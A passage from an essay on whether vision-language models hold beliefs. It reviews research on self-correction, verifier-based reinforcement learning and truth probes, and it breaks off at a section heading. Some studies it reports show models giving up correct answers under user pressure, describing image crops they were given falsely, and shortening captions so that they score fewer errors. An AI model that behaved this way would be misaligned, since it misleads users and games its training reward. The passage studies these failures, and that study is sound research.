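Keeping a correction is of no use to a system that can't make one. Reynolds asks what it takes to detect and repair a new error, and applies the question to an "arrangement", which means a model together with whatever prompts, tools, sensors and reviewers are active for a given task. This is roughly what we have called the deployed system. The paper sets five conditions:

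1. Access to the target. Differences in the thing the claim is about must reach the system.
2. Detectability. The system must be able to register a mismatch against some standard that it can consult.
3. Independence of the check. The checking route must not simply repeat the error of the route that produced the answer.
4. Attribution. The mismatch must be specific enough to guide a response.
5. Effective uptake. The system must be able to make a change that brings the answer closer to the target, and make it in time.

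All five conditions must hold along one connected path. If an independent monitor correctly raises an alarm when a thermometer drifts, but everybody ignores the alarm, the first four conditions hold and the reading still goes uncorrected. Above a minimum, each condition can be met to different degrees, and Reynolds declines to combine them into a single score.

The paper, a single-author preprint, is about correction, so applying it to belief takes a further argument. Shanahan holds that a believer must be able to update "appropriately" on evidence, but doesn't say what that involves. Reynolds's conditions are a plausible way to fill this in. Without access, a change of answer isn't a response to evidence about the thing in question; without an independent check, agreement adds no support; and without attribution and uptake, the model receives the evidence but doesn't benefit from it. If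 Shanahan is right about updating, a believer should therefore meet these conditions for at least some of the things it has beliefs about.

Meeting the five conditions isn't enough for belief, though. A thermometer that resets itself whenever its monitor raises an alarm meets them all but has no beliefs. Reynolds also counts a human reviewer as part of the system. That makes sense for judging how reliable the system's output is, but for belief it matters whether the correction happens in the model or in the reviewer. When an editor corrects a mistake in an article, that doesn't change what the author believes.

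### Rereading an answer

Vision-language models that reason in writing often produce sentences such as "Wait, let me check the figure again". The picture's vectors are still in the input at that point, so the first of the five conditions can hold. The third is doubtful. If the encoder lost the dog's fifth leg, checking means consulting the same vectors that led to the wrong count, so it provides no independent evidence.

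*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests detection in a way that avoids this problem. The researchers made 800 pairs of pictures, mostly diagrams, charts and exam figures, that looked alike but required different answers. A model first reasoned about one picture. The researchers then replaced it with the other, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's own text, and let the model continue. The earlier reasoning was wrong about the new picture, and the new picture's vectors contained the evidence the model needed to notice the error.

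In a second version, the user asked the model in a new turn to check the picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the second picture for the two models tested in both versions.

| Model | Second picture alone | After its own "let me check" | After a user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, without long reasoning | 69.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 76.0 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
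| Qwen3-VL-235B, without long reasoning | 81.1 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning version | 88.8 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

The reasoning versions did worse than the others when prompted only by their own sentence, although they were better at reading the second picture by itself. The more of its earlier reasoning a model had in its context, the less often it detected the change. The results were no better when the team swapped the picture at a point where the model had written such a sentence unprompted.

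The models could still use the picture. When the team doubled the smaller reasoning model's attention to it, accuracy rose from 36.6 to 54.8 per cent. Without that change, the model's own text influenced its answers more than the picture did.

Pictures don't normally change mid-sentence, so training did little to teach the models to check for it. Someone writing notes about a photograph on her desk wouldn't expect a swap either. But if she wrote "I've just looked at it again" and her notes didn't match the photograph now on her desk, we would doubt that she had looked. Shi and colleagues tested only openly available models, because the method requires writing into the model's own text, which commercial services don't support.

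Ordinary training gives models few chances to learn to check their own answers. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, and that models seldom produce an answer that starts wrong and ends right, so there is little self-correction to reward. Some reports of successful self-correction are also misleading. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), which is about text models, notes that certain gains depended on feedback from the correct answers, so the models were not finding their own mistakes.

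### When the user says "look again"

The last column of the table shows that the largest reasoning model recovered from 34.1 to 85.4 per cent when a user asked it to re-examine the picture, even with the same earlier reasoning in its input. *ReGround* (2026) similarly shows a model the same picture again in a new turn. Good training data brought negligible gains when the picture was not shown again.

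In Reynolds's terms, the complete arrangement of model and user can correct itself here. The user only prompts the model, and the model does the looking. This is more than an editor's silent correction, and it resembles what we expect of the woman who says the pot is full and looks again when we doubt her.

But Shi and colleagues' test can't tell us how a model behaves when its first answer was right, since the swap usually made that answer wrong. Reynolds accordingly wants two rates: how often a system repairs an error when there is one, and how often it makes a harmful change when there isn't. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that a second look corrects, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

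accuracy after the second look = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

Suppose the first answers are right 80 per cent of the time and a second look corrects half of the mistakes. If the second look also makes 10 per cent of the right answers wrong, accuracy rises to 82 per cent, but if it makes 20 per cent of them wrong, accuracy falls to 74 per cent. The more accurate the first answers are, the more important it is that the second look leaves correct ones unchanged.

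*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models abandon a correct answer about a picture when a user contradicts it. It used questions about clock faces, pathology slides, mathematical figures and photographs of people that a model had already answered correctly. In one version of the test, a user then replied with a wrong answer, either as a bare assertion or backed by a belief, confidence, claimed authority or what other people think. Averaged over these five kinds of pressure, Grok-4.2-Reasoning adopted the wrong answer 11 per cent of the time, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview 24 per cent, GPT-5.4-Mini 44 per cent, Claude-Sonnet-4.6 51 per cent and Mistral-Small-4 54 per cent.

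A model that reads pathology slides poorly should give some weight to a user who may be a pathologist. But a model that was weighing testimony would presumably trust a claimed expert more than somebody who offers no credentials. When the wrong answer came with the original question, the models adopted it more often if the user simply asserted it (58 per cent of the time on average) than if the user claimed authority (45 per cent). Perhaps they took the bare assertion as a premise they were supposed to accept, but that would be a strange way to treat a statement about the time on a visible clock.

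Pressure often changed the model's answer by changing its reasoning, but the model could still answer correctly. When Islam and colleagues restored a model's original reasoning on the mathematical figures and let it answer again, it recovered 79.2 per cent of the correct answers it had abandoned.

Users can mislead a model without suggesting a wrong answer. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) had users dispute models' moral judgements about pictures without offering new evidence. Open models changed their judgements 33.5 to 42.9 per cent of the time on average, and commercial ones 7.3 to 16.4 per cent. Changes from a right judgement to a wrong one were considerably more common than the reverse.

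This is a kind of uptake, because what the user says changes the answer. Reynolds describes such systems as tracking the wrong target, because they respond to approval when they should respond to the facts. People also give way to group pressure, but we can often say that they privately believed what they saw, because they return to their own view when the group has gone. For a model, we would need similar evidence that a view survives while the answer changes. The restored reasoning isn't such evidence, because the experimenters put it back.

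### Zooming and cropping

Enlarging part of a picture can give a model details that were missing from its first view. If a photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and the name tag on the dog's collar takes up 40 of them, the tag is only about 9 pixels wide after Gemma 3 shrinks the photograph to 896 pixels. That is less than a single patch, and rereading won't bring back the name. If a program first cuts out a region 400 pixels wide and enlarges it to 896, the tag is about 90 pixels wide and covers about six patches across. The crop also makes the check somewhat more independent, at least for mistakes caused by lost detail, but mistakes that came from expecting the usual may well remain.

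Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tested whether closer views help models overcome their expectations about a picture. Their test, PriVE-Bench, has 1,469 altered pictures. For example, an animal has the wrong number of wings, a familiar logo has changed, or the tumour in a brain scan comes from a different type of scan than the tissue around it. Without closer views, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each got about 47 per cent of the answers right. The team then gave the models either a crop of the relevant region or the full picture with an enlarged view beside it.

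The better of these two views raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points and GPT-5's by 4.5. For six open models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families, the change ranged from −5.7 to +0.5 points. Crops raised accuracy on common objects by an average of 4.4 points, but even the better view lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on counting, where the model still has to count a bird's wings, for example, after they are enlarged.

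Seven of the eight models improved by 0.7 to 11.4 points when given the original picture alongside the altered one. The original gives the model a standard for comparison, which is Reynolds's second condition, but it can also cue the model toward what is usual. When the alteration had removed part of an object, adding the original made performance worse on average.

These results come from a hard test. The team switched reasoning off and deliberately reminded the models of the usual answer in the prompts, and the models date from 2025. But the test was easy in one respect, because the team chose which region to enlarge, and a model working on its own would also have to find that region.

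Some models check claims against a picture by requesting crops of it as they reason. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three small open models of this kind, using large photographs in which the object in question is hard to find. The models requested crops for more than 94 per cent of the questions, but this improved their accuracy by at most 3 points. The researchers then replaced each model's first crop with one that either showed the object or didn't. DeepEyes reported that the object was present in 98.8 per cent of the crops that didn't contain it, while CodeV reported that it was absent from 87.9 per cent of the crops that did.

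DeepEyes still often answers the user's question correctly, because it can read the answer from the whole photograph. But its descriptions of a crop hardly depend on the crop, so although they are worded as observations, we shouldn't take them to express beliefs about what the crop shows.

In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a model that never received the image crops it requested. Each request returned only a short message that the program had skipped the image. Across six tests, this model scored 1.4 points higher on average than one given the same training with real crops. Shao and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from writing down where to look and what to look for. But the original model had a higher average than either when it answered directly without tools, so the training may not have helped overall. Shao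 and colleagues used one model with 7 billion parameters, and they expect that harder tasks could make the crops themselves necessary.

Larger systems have more varied ways of checking. *Solve Vision with Code* (2026) recorded how coding agents, which write and run programs, worked on visual problems. On average, Claude Code inspected images 2.8 times per task and measured pixels directly 3.3 times. In 94.0 per cent of tasks it checked the picture its program had drawn, while Codex did so in 13.8 per cent. These figures don't measure how often a system catches a mistake. But a program that measures the colour of a strawberry doesn't use the model's visual encoder, so its result can contradict the model's claim in a way that rereading can't.

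The failures with crops also seem to depend on how the models learned to use them. When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy without crops rose from 71.9 to 83.3 per cent, while its false reports of seeing the object rose from 51.7 to 100 per cent of the crops that lacked it. As more questions became answerable from the whole picture, the reward for a correct answer gave the model less reason to describe the crops accurately. The team therefore trained another model only on questions for which a correct crop still made a difference:

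accuracy with the crop − accuracy without it ≥ δ

Here δ is a minimum gain. The team remeasured both accuracies as the model improved. They also included pictures with the evidence hidden, for which the correct response was that the question had no answer. The resulting model correctly identified whether a substituted crop contained the object 94.5 per cent of the time. When its own crops missed the object, it still reported seeing it in 18.2 per cent of cases.

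## Would training on verified claims turn a model's statements into beliefs?

Zhao and colleagues' model learned to describe its crops accurately because they trained it on questions where the crop affected the reward. So training can tie a model's statements more closely to what a picture shows. Shanahan relied on this possibility when he imagined a system that makes claims about a picture, checks them against it, and fine-tunes its language model to avoid the false ones. Engineers have since built systems that come close to this, which raises the question of whether the concession he made about the imaginary system also applies to them.

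### How the loop works

Suppose a model is given a photograph of an empty kennel and samples eight statements from its probabilities. Six report a dog and two report that there is none. A verifier gives each true statement a reward of 1 and each false one 0, so the average reward is 0.25. The true statements score 0.75 above this average and the false ones 0.25 below it. A program then adjusts the model's weights to make the true statements more probable and the false ones less probable, in proportion to these differences. It does the same for thousands of other pictures.

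If all eight statements had been false, none would have scored above the average, and the model would have learned nothing from the picture. The model must occasionally make a true statement, even if only by luck, for training to reinforce it.

Repeated over many pictures, the procedure pushes the weights θ toward the largest possible value of

E[V(picture, statement)] − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π₀)

V is the verifier's verdict, 1 or 0, and E is the average over the training pictures and the statements the model makes about them. The rest of the formula is a penalty for differing from the original model. π_θ is the probability the model now gives to a statement, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training. KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, as the average of log(π_θ/π₀) over the statements the model now makes. A statement whose probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.8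 adds log 8, or about 2.1, each time the model makes it. β sets how much KL counts against the reward.

Without the penalty, a model might find odd phrasing that the verifier always accepts and lose its ability to write normally. Still, some recent work leaves it out. *HopChain* (2026), a paper on training data for visual reasoning, states the goal only as maximizing expected reward.

### A verifier that looks at kennels

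The formula uses the verifier's verdict in place of the truth. To see how much this matters, we can return to the 1,000 invented pictures, of which 900 show both a dog and a kennel or neither, and 100 show only one of the two. Suppose the model can learn one of two rules: say "dog" when there is a dog, or say "dog" when there is a kennel. The table shows the average reward each rule would earn.

| Verifier and pictures | Kennel rule | Dog rule |
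|---|---|---|
| Verifier recognises dogs perfectly | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Verifier goes by kennels | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Verifier recognises dogs, but one verdict in ten is wrong at random | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Verifier recognises dogs perfectly, but dogs and kennels always appear together | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The verifier that relies on kennels and the one that errs at random are both right 90 per cent of the time, but they push training in opposite directions. Random mistakes lower the reward for both rules and leave the dog rule ahead. The kennel verifier makes the same mistakes as the kennel rule, so it rewards every one of them. Reynolds therefore proposes measuring how often a verifier repeats the errors of the system it checks. For the kennel rule, this figure is 100 per cent with the kennel verifier and 10 per cent with the random one.

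In the last row, training includes no empty kennels, so even a perfect verifier doesn't help, just as captions didn't. The drift penalty would then favour whichever rule the original model was closer to. If that was the kennel rule, the system could pass every check in training and still report a dog the first time it was shown an empty kennel.

### People as verifiers

The earliest systems like Shanahan's relied on people's judgments. For *RLHF-V* (2023), people corrected the false parts of a model's descriptions of pictures. The team then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable without computing a separate reward. False descriptions became less common, and the improvement was greater for long answers than for short ones. For LLaVA-RLHF, from the same year, people compared whole answers. Correcting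 parts of an answer gives the model more precise information about what was wrong, but *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it costs more and is hard to scale up to large collections of pictures.

People also miss errors. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), 65 volunteers checked claims about pictures, with five people checking each claim and a limit of 20 seconds per claim. Most noticed when a description called a cloudy sky clear. They had more trouble when a description called a boat wooden and the picture didn't show clearly what it was made of. If the verifiers in Shanahan's loop were people like these, and four out of five accepted a false statement, it would get an average reward of 0.8, so the loop would do little to discourage it.

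Pang and colleagues avoided this problem by rewarding answers that matched reference answers, which people had already checked against the pictures. They trained three small open models this way, then trained them again with a larger penalty for errors the volunteers tended to miss. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on test questions, separately for errors that people catch easily and errors that they often miss or are slow to find.

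| Model | Easy to catch: before | after | Hard to catch: before | after | after, with larger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 49.6 | 23.4 | 72.1 | 55.5 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.0 | 17.4 | 62.1 | 41.1 | 35.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 46.6 | 19.4 | 67.3 | 43.2 | 34.9 |

Training with ordinary rewards removed 49 to 58 per cent of the errors that are easy to catch, but only 23 to 36 per cent of those that are hard to catch. The models became more accurate, but a larger share of their remaining errors were hard for users to notice. The larger penalty reduced this imbalance but did not eliminate it. The test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so these improvements were easier to achieve than improvements on unfamiliar material would be.

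In the wooden boat example, the boat might really be wooden. If the reviewers mark the claim as an error because the picture doesn't support it, the model learns to say what the picture supports. That is a good habit in a believer, but it is a different standard from truth, because a lucky guess can be true without the picture supporting it.

### Models as verifiers

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) comes closer to Shanahan's description, because its verifier checks separate claims against the picture while training is under way. The model in training was a version of Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters. For each of 10,000 pictures it wrote eight long captions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview compared each caption with a reference caption, listed the points on which they differed, and looked at the picture to decide which caption was right about each. It could also decide that both were right or both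 wrong. In one version of the method, the reward was

R = 1 − (weighted errors) / (largest weight × number of differences)

Suppose a minor error has a weight of 1 and a serious error has a weight of 3 (the weights are invented). A caption differs from the reference on ten points. If two of those differences are serious errors and one is a minor error, the caption scores 1 − 7/30, or about 0.77.

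The team also tried a simpler method, in which Gemini gave each caption one overall score. False claims fell quickly, but the model had learned to avoid errors by saying less, so its captions became much shorter and left out more of what the pictures showed. With the claim-by-claim reward above, false claims fell steadily and omissions rose much less.

Shanahan's system has the same loophole. He asks only that the model learn not to make false statements, and a model that never says anything meets that requirement. Someone who wants true beliefs about a garden has to find out what is in it, not just avoid mistakes. *ClaimDiff-RL* therefore penalised omissions. It also counted phrases such as "possibly" and "A or B" as errors where the picture was clear, and subtracted a little more from any caption that used many of them. This last penalty could discourage honest doubt about an unclear picture.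 Other rewards have led models to write too much. *CCCaption* (2026) lists overly wordy descriptions and severe hallucinations among the problems that reinforcement learning has brought to captioning.

It is unclear how independent the verifier was of the model. Gemini wrote the reference captions and judged the differences, and it had already written the captions for the two million pictures on which the team first trained the model. If Gemini regularly mistakes one breed of dog for another, the model will have learned the mistake from those captions, the reference caption will repeat it, and Gemini will probably judge it correct. Gemini also judged the final test, but there it had captions written by people for comparison.

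### Right answers without better seeing

Most reinforcement learning on visual tasks doesn't check the model's descriptions. In the usual method, called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", the model reasons in writing about a geometry diagram, for example, and a program checks whether its final answer matches the answer key. *HopChain* computes the reward from the model's response and the correct answer, without using the picture. Whoever wrote the answer key did any checking against the picture.

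A model can get more answers right without seeing any better. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) reports that training on geometry problems, with rewards only for correct and properly formatted answers, did not significantly change how well a model perceived the figures in 50 other problems. It also reports that models trained to reason tend to describe pictures falsely more often than models that answer directly. Such rewards don't penalize a model for misreading a diagram if its final answer is right, as it may be when two errors cancel. To prevent this, *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a verifier that checks the model's statements about the image at each stage of its reasoning.

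The phrase "trained on verified claims" covers very different cases. When a model is rewarded for choosing option C, its choice has been verified, but the sentence "the angle at B looks obtuse" in its reasoning may never have been.

### Is it still only a skewed distribution?

Shanahan's view that fine-tuning only slightly skews a distribution of words is a reason to doubt that a model's statements would become beliefs, even if all its descriptions were checked. In his example, a model before fine-tuning might complete "Boris Frump is a", about a controversial politician, with a compliment as often as with a crude insult. If raters prefer neutral answers, the fine-tuned model will call him "a well-known politician".

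The formula for the training goal shows in what sense this is correct. For any one picture, the probabilities that maximise it are

π(statement) ∝ π₀(statement) × exp(V/β)

The best possible model thus multiplies the original probability of every approved statement by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the original model, shown an empty kennel, gives "There is a dog" a probability of 0.95 and "There is no dog" a probability of 0.05. With β = 1, the probability of the true statement rises to about 0.13. With β = 0.1, it rises to 0.999. Both results are skewed versions of the original distribution, but the second is more than slightly skewed.

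The direction of the skew also matters. Raters who reward tact about Frump would reward it whatever he was like, whereas a verifier's verdict on "There is a dog" depends on whether the picture shows one. Shanahan would say that we are now asking the model which likely words a verifier would approve of. If the verifier is accurate, those words will nearly always be a true statement about the picture.

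If fine-tuning only skews a distribution, it is puzzling that he thought talk of belief less problematic for a system fine-tuned on verified claims. The best explanation is that he was talking about the whole system, including the verifier, as he was with the chatbot connected to Wikipedia. On this reading, talk of belief is less problematic only while the verifier is running. In the systems described above, the verifier ran during training, and people then use the model without it.

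A model trained with an accurate verifier on enough pictures of empty kennels will base its answer on the dog rather than the kennel, and it will keep doing so after the engineers switch the verifier off. This addresses Shanahan's worry about kennels, but not his requirement that a believer be able to update its beliefs.

### Truth as the aim of belief

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) give training for truth a much larger role. They assume that a language model's internal states represent things, and ask whether any of these states could be beliefs. Since beliefs are defective when false, they argue that a state can be a belief only if being true is part of what it is supposed to achieve.

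In their view, pretraining doesn't give a model any states of this kind. A pretrained model's states are supposed to help predict the training text. True representations will often help, but a false and simpler one might sometimes predict the text better, and it would then be doing what it was supposed to do. For example, if the captions used to train a vision-language model describe cardboard dogs as dogs, a state that treats them as dogs is successful.

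Hofweber and colleagues describe three ways a model could acquire truth as a standard. Engineers can fine-tune it with rewards for truthful answers. They can train it on text chosen because it is true, rather than text that merely happens to be true. Or they can connect the model to the world through something like a camera, so that its states respond to what is there.

A camera alone can't settle whether a vision-language model has beliefs. During pretraining, even a state that responds to the picture is still meant to help match a caption. Hofweber and colleagues say that the states must be "properly connected" to the perceptual system. For a vision-language model, that seems to require training that rewards accuracy about the picture.

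### When contradictions become a fault

Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a model ought to be consistent depends on whether it aims at truth. A person with contradictory beliefs is breaking a rule of rationality, but no such rules apply to a toaster. A pretrained model is like the toaster in this respect. Its training text is full of contradictions, and a model that reproduces them has learned that text well. If a model aims at truth, however, it ought to be consistent, because when its beliefs contradict each other, at least one of them must be false.

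They extend the argument to degrees of belief. To measure a model's credence in a claim, they ask it whether the claim is true and compare the total probability of all the ways of agreeing with that of all the ways of disagreeing:

credence = P(agrees) / (P(agrees) + P(disagrees))

Suppose we ask a model whether there is a dog in a picture. It assigns a probability of 0.56 to answers meaning "yes", 0.14 to answers meaning "no", and the rest to other replies. Its credence that there is a dog is therefore 0.56/(0.56 + 0.14), or 0.8. We then ask whether there is no dog, and get a credence of 0.5. The two credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.3.

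Hofweber and colleagues show what is wrong with this using the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. If there is a dog, the model scores (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.29. If there isn't, it scores 0.89. Credences of 0.65 and 0.35 would have scored 0.245 and 0.845. These are closer to the truth in both cases, so we can tell they are better without looking at the picture. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that incoherent credences can always be improved in this way.

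The argument applies only to something that aims to be accurate. If a model is meant to reproduce its training text, and that text supports "yes" to both questions to just this extent, its numbers need no correction. Training for truth matters to their argument because it provides a standard by which the contradiction counts as a fault.

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a practical difficulty. Most models are first trained on inconsistent text and then rewarded for truth, so when a model contradicts itself, we can't easily tell whether the training for truth has failed or the model is accurately reproducing inconsistencies in the text. They suggest training models from scratch on artificial text with a known amount of inconsistency.

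Hofweber and colleagues are also too generous about which models qualify. They count models trained with human feedback as trained for truthfulness, but people often reward answers for being agreeable or confident. Reynolds insists on separating rewards based on a rater's approval from rewards based on an independent check, because they train a model toward different targets. The models that gave up correct answers about clock faces when a user contradicted them may well have learned to do so from approval-based rewards. Hofweber and colleagues do raise a related worry, that feedback may connect a model only to what the raters believe. But that need not disqualify the model, since children also learn from parents who are sometimes wrong but are still trying to teach them the truth.

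A more serious limitation is that aiming at truth isn't enough to make something a belief. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" is wrong, but nobody thinks it believes the tank is full. Hofweber and colleagues call truth a minimal requirement, and we should treat it as one. If they are right, training on verified claims removes an obstacle to belief but doesn't supply everything else that belief needs.

### What the history of a state adds

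Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that states inside a network get their functions from what training selects, so a reward can give a state a purpose. In their example, judges rank pairs of answers solely by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods, and fine-tuning makes the higher-ranked answers more probable. Internal states that track the facts help produce those answers, so training preserves and strengthens these states, and tracking the facts becomes their function.

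The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a marginal procedure. Pretraining gives models nearly all of their abilities, so it would be odd if a little extra training made the difference between states that are about the world and states that aren't. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's states can be about the world even if the system isn't impressive, as is true of many simple animals. This reply seems right, because a little training can change what counts as success even if it barely changes the model's behaviour.

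But if an untrained network with the right weights fails to refer because it lacks the right history, then two trained models with the same weights can also differ in whether their states refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine one model that has been pretrained and fine-tuned, and another that has only been pretrained but by coincidence ends up with exactly the same weights. Any states that owe their connection to the world to fine-tuning in the first model would lack that connection in the second. If we add Hofweber and colleagues' requirement, the first model might believe that there is a dog in the picture while the second does not, even though both compute the same numbers from the same pixels.

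Shanahan can't accept this, because he holds that the nature of the finished model matters most. He also points out that a fine-tuned model is equivalent to one trained in the ordinary way on a larger body of text that includes what raters would approve of. With an astronomical number of raters, ratings alone could even produce an ordinary language model. If so, a model trained on verdicts can't differ in kind from one trained on captions.

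Both sides could agree that training on captions and training on verified claims usually produce models that behave differently. People rarely write down what a picture doesn't show, so a caption such as "a wooden kennel on a lawn" tells the model little about whether "There is a dog" would have been false. A verifier judges the statements that the model itself makes, including false ones that no caption writer would have thought to deny. It can also reject "This is a live dog" when the dog is cardboard, even if a thousand captions describe it as live. We can test for the resulting differences in the finished model's behavior without knowing how it was trained.

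### Correction that has stopped

Reynolds accepts that training with a verifier involves real correction. While a good enough verifier is running, all five conditions for correcting a mistake can hold. But the correction covers only what the verifier checked, and it ends when training ends. The finished model keeps the results, which Reynolds calls derivative answerability, in contrast to live answerability, where a new mistake can still affect what the system says. A model that has learned arithmetic from a checker will probably add correctly, but it can't tell whether a figure somebody gives it today is right. Similarly, a model that learned from a thousand empty kennels can't discover that it has misread a new photograph unless something in its present situation lets it.

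A model inherits the effects of whatever corrections shaped its training data and rewards, and those corrections need not have been aimed at truth. Reynolds gives the example of a model trained on propaganda, which inherits the results of a long process of revision aimed at persuading an audience.

Hofweber and colleagues see a further difference between fine-tuning and changing one's mind. When engineers adjust the weights, they change the model from outside, and the model doesn't respond to a reason. If a surgeon removed a false belief from someone's brain, we wouldn't say that the patient had changed their mind. Whether this counts against Shanahan's system depends on what we include in the system. If it includes the verifier and the program that adjusts the weights, the system has corrected itself, though any human checkers in it may deserve the credit.

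A person can form beliefs using a skill that is no longer being corrected. A radiologist might learn to tell harmless nodules from cancers by comparing her readings with biopsies, then move to reading scans for distant hospitals and never hear what happens to the patients. Her skill comes from corrections that stopped years ago, yet she plainly believes that the nodule on her screen is harmless. We would still expect her to look again if a surgeon called to say that the patient had lost weight, and to remember the case if she turned out to be wrong.

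A frozen vision-language model trained with a good verifier can have something like her inherited skill. It can also partly meet the other expectation, because a user can supply new evidence and ask it to look again, though models respond unevenly in experiments on second looks. It won't remember the case. When it reports a dog that isn't there, we have more reason to say it is making a mistake, in the sense that matters for belief, than we would for a model trained only on captions, but no more reason to think it can find the mistake. This difference between the two models is real, but smaller than the difference between a believer and a non-believer.

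Training on verified claims also has a limit, because the verifier checks only the model's sentences. It would reward a model that answered "Is there a dog?" and "Are there any animals?" through two unconnected processes, as long as both answers were true. A person who believes there is a dog answers both questions from that one belief. We would have to look inside the network to tell whether training had produced a single state behind both answers or many separate habits of answering correctly.

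## Does anything inside the model work as a belief?

A representationalist would look for a single state behind a model's answers to "Is there a dog?" and "Are there any animals?". *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that such a state should meet. The paper is about text models, but we can apply the same standards to a state that represents a picture.

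Herrmann and Levinstein have a practical reason for looking inside the network. An economist can find out how likely someone thinks rain is by offering her a bet, but a model can't collect winnings and may not be motivated by them. But researchers can read and change every number inside an open model, which nobody can do with a brain. They therefore look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that marks a claim as true or false and helps determine what the model says next. They accept that many theories of belief don't require one.

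### Four standards

The first standard is accuracy. The beliefs we read from the model's internal state should mostly be true, at least for claims the model ought to know about, because otherwise they couldn't help explain why it does well. Similarly, someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, but not about harder subjects such as monetary policy. For a vision-language model, an obvious case could be whether a clear photograph shows a dog.

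To be coherent, the state must respond to what a sentence claims rather than how it is worded. It should treat "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" the same way, and treat their negations the opposite way. It should also cover combined claims, such as "There is a dog and a kennel". Without coherence, we couldn't say what the model takes the world to be like.

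Uniformity requires the same method of reading the state to work for claims about dogs, cities and numbers. This standard is mainly for our benefit. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but we couldn't discover its view on a new subject unless we already knew where to look.

Finally, the model must use the state. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella over a newspaper for a walk in the rain. If researchers alter the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true so that it marks the claim as false, the model's recommendation should get worse. A state that fails this test may be accurate, coherent and uniform but have no effect on what the model does.

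A state can meet each of the four standards to a greater or lesser degree. The standards don't include Shanahan's condition that a believer update its beliefs in response to evidence, because Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs at one time should relate to its beliefs at another. A state could therefore meet all four standards without meeting Shanahan's condition.

### How a truth probe works

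To look for such a state, researchers run a model on many statements whose truth they know, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". For each statement they record the vector h that one layer computes at the last word. A simple probe averages the vectors for the true statements and those for the false ones, then takes the difference:

d = mean(h for true statements) − mean(h for false statements)

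The probe scores a new statement by computing d·h, which means multiplying the matching numbers in d and h and adding the results. It classifies the statement as true if the score is above a threshold. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had two, and the averages were (4, 1) for true statements and (0, 1) for false ones. Then d is (4, 0), and the threshold is 8, halfway between the groups' average scores of 16 and 0. A new statement with the vector (3, 5) scores 12, so the probe classifies it as true.

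According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Marks and Tegmark found that this method did worse than a trained classifier on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model but about equally well on larger models.

Researchers next try the probe on topics it wasn't trained on, which tests uniformity. To test use, they alter the state while the network is running. For example, subtracting d from (3, 5) gives (−1, 5), which scores −4 and falls on the false side. If the model now tends to answer "False" when asked whether the statement is true, it was probably relying on that part of the vector.

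### Companions of truth

The main objection to truth probes is that they may detect something that merely accompanies truth. Researchers need statements whose truth is settled, and nearly all of these are also widely believed and easy to look up. A probe that detects whether a statement is commonly asserted could therefore get a perfect score. Requiring coherence doesn't solve this problem because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, "most Westerners believe this" is roughly as coherent as truth.

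Azaria and Mitchell published an accurate truth probe for text models in 2023, but the statements they used included no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The drop occurred even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), which also covers only text, suggests that the problem came partly from the choice of layers. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements were nearly perfect on such statements but rated negated statements as more likely to be true when they were false. Perhaps these layers represent the association between "Paris" and "capital of France" but not the effect of the "not". In the middle layers, probes trained on the same affirmative statements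 also worked well on negated ones.

Another difficulty is that a probe with only two answers must label every claim true or false. If a photograph shows a closed kennel, a sensible viewer neither accepts nor rejects "There is a dog inside". *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that common linear classifiers don't find a reliable direction for truth in text models, and instead proposes a probe with a third category, "neither".

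Each of these improvements addresses a particular weakness, but none rules out every property that tends to accompany truth. Pictures offer a way to remove the most troublesome one, which is being commonly said. Nobody has yet said anything about a photograph taken this morning, and if it shows a dog with five legs, the common statement that dogs have four legs is false of that dog.

### Does the caption fit the picture?

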